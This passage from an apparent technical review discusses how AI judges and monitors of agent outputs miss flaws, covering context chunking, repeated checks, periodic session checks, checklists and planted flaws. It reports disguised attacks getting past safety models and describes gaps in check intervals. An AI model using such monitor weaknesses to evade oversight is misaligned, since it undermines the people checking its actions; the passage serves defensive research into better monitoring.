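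Splitting an output into pieces fails when the flaw depends on parts that are far apart. In one test of the coffee-ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, a customer asks what is in the cart, then mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that sees only the last message can't tell whether the cart contains milk. Similarly, a command to delete a database may look fine unless the judge also sees a message from two hours earlier, in which the user switched the agent to the live server.

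Overlapping the pieces preserves connections only between nearby parts. Zhang and colleagues propose giving the judge a record of important facts, such as the contents of the cart before and after each step and any allergy the customer has mentioned. For a coding agent, the record could include which server the agent is using and what the user has forbidden. They haven't tested this, and a record can leave out a fact the judge needs.

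Another option is to let the judge look things up. Trębacz and colleagues compared GPT-5 reviewing only the changed lines of code with GPT-5 able to search the whole codebase and run programs. With search and execution, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. This suggests that a judge can use distant information without reading everything in one long prompt, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra context from that of running the code.

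#### Repeated checks and reminders

Checking the same item several times helps only if the judge's answers vary. Kisielewicz and colleagues used an automated search to disguise attacks and got 43% of them past the model Jev. When they submitted the same requests again, Jev flagged them in 60% of its answers. Three checks would catch about 94% of these requests if each had a 60% chance of being flagged every time, but 60% is an average, and Jev may never flag some of them. Clef, a similar model from Cloudflare, gave the same answer every time it checked a request, so repeating the check would not have caught any of the 26% of attacks that got past it.

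Developers can also check a long session at several points as it grows, so that the judge sees each action soon after it happens. Rereading the whole session after every action takes a lot of compute, since the judge would read about 500,000 actions in total for a session of 1,000. Checking after every 50 actions cuts that to 10,500, but the agent could take up to 49 more actions after a destructive one before the next check.

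A remedy that takes fewer resources is to repeat the main instructions at intervals throughout a long log. These reminders could help a judge that loses track of its instructions but would detect the flaw in a short input. They are less likely to help if the judge would miss the flaw even in a short input. Researchers still need to test reminders on naturally occurring flaws.

### Checklists and a route to a decision

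A checklist can give a judge somewhere to record flaws that a general score leaves out. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people found in the ordering agent involved things the judge had no category for, such as tracking the cart, getting confirmation, recovering from errors and handling allergies. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding these categories. They predict this would fix the labels on problems the judge already detects, but would do little for problems that span several messages unless the judge also gets a record of the conversation. Nobody has yet tested either change on this system.

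Specific questions are probably better than broad ones. "Does this command delete data that the user didn't mention?" gives the judge a definite fact to check, while a judge asked "Is this command safe?" may apply whatever standard it learned in training. But a list of specific questions covers only the flaws that somebody thought of, so it should also include an open question about any other serious harm.

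More detailed instructions can lead to more false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain its decision and propose fixes can make it criticise correct code more often. OpenAI found that when its critic made more comments, it was more likely to find a given bug but also made more false or trivial comments. A long checklist may therefore catch more flaws partly by making the judge stricter about everything. Developers need to test it on harmless outputs as well as flawed ones to find out whether it also improves sensitivity (d').

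A finding also has to lead to a decision, and the ordering agent's judge wrote notes that never did. At OpenAI, programmers change their code after about 53% of the AI reviewer's comments. That rate may be fine for ordinary suggestions, but nobody should be able to miss a warning about a deleted database. A system can pause a flagged action until a person or a second judge approves or rejects it, as Auto-review does for actions that need more access.

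The same rule should cover missing verdicts. When a call to the fast model fails, the system in *HydroJEV* always sends the case for review rather than treating the failure as harmless.

### Can planted flaws alert an AI judge?

Planted targets help people mainly by making targets seem more common. They don't have this effect on an AI evaluator that starts afresh on every call, because it has no record of earlier targets. Developers can still use planted targets to measure the evaluator's recall or train a new version. They should use different kinds of targets for training and testing, because an evaluator may do well on the kinds it trained on and still miss others.

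Planting flawed items could affect a judge that sees many items in one prompt, or one whose prompt includes flawed examples. But in the one small test by Ahmad and colleagues, making most of the examples bad did not make the judge stricter. Developers who only want a judge to flag more can lower its cut-off for flagging, which is easier to control.

Planted flaws could also lead developers to change the cut-off for flagging an output. If developers require half of all flags to be correct, and count flags on planted flaws as correct, they could lower the cut-off, and the evaluator would find more real flaws. Setting the cut-off by how much worse a missed flaw is than a false alarm would achieve this without planting flaws.

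The case for planting flaws is strongest in a second stage with human reviewers. In the earlier example, only 1.9% of the 5,090 outputs these reviewers receive are flawed, which is rare enough for people to miss many of the flaws. Adding 500 planted flaws after the first stage would raise the share to about 11% and give reviewers about 10% more work. The experiments on people suggest this would modestly improve detection, provided the planted flaws resemble the real ones.
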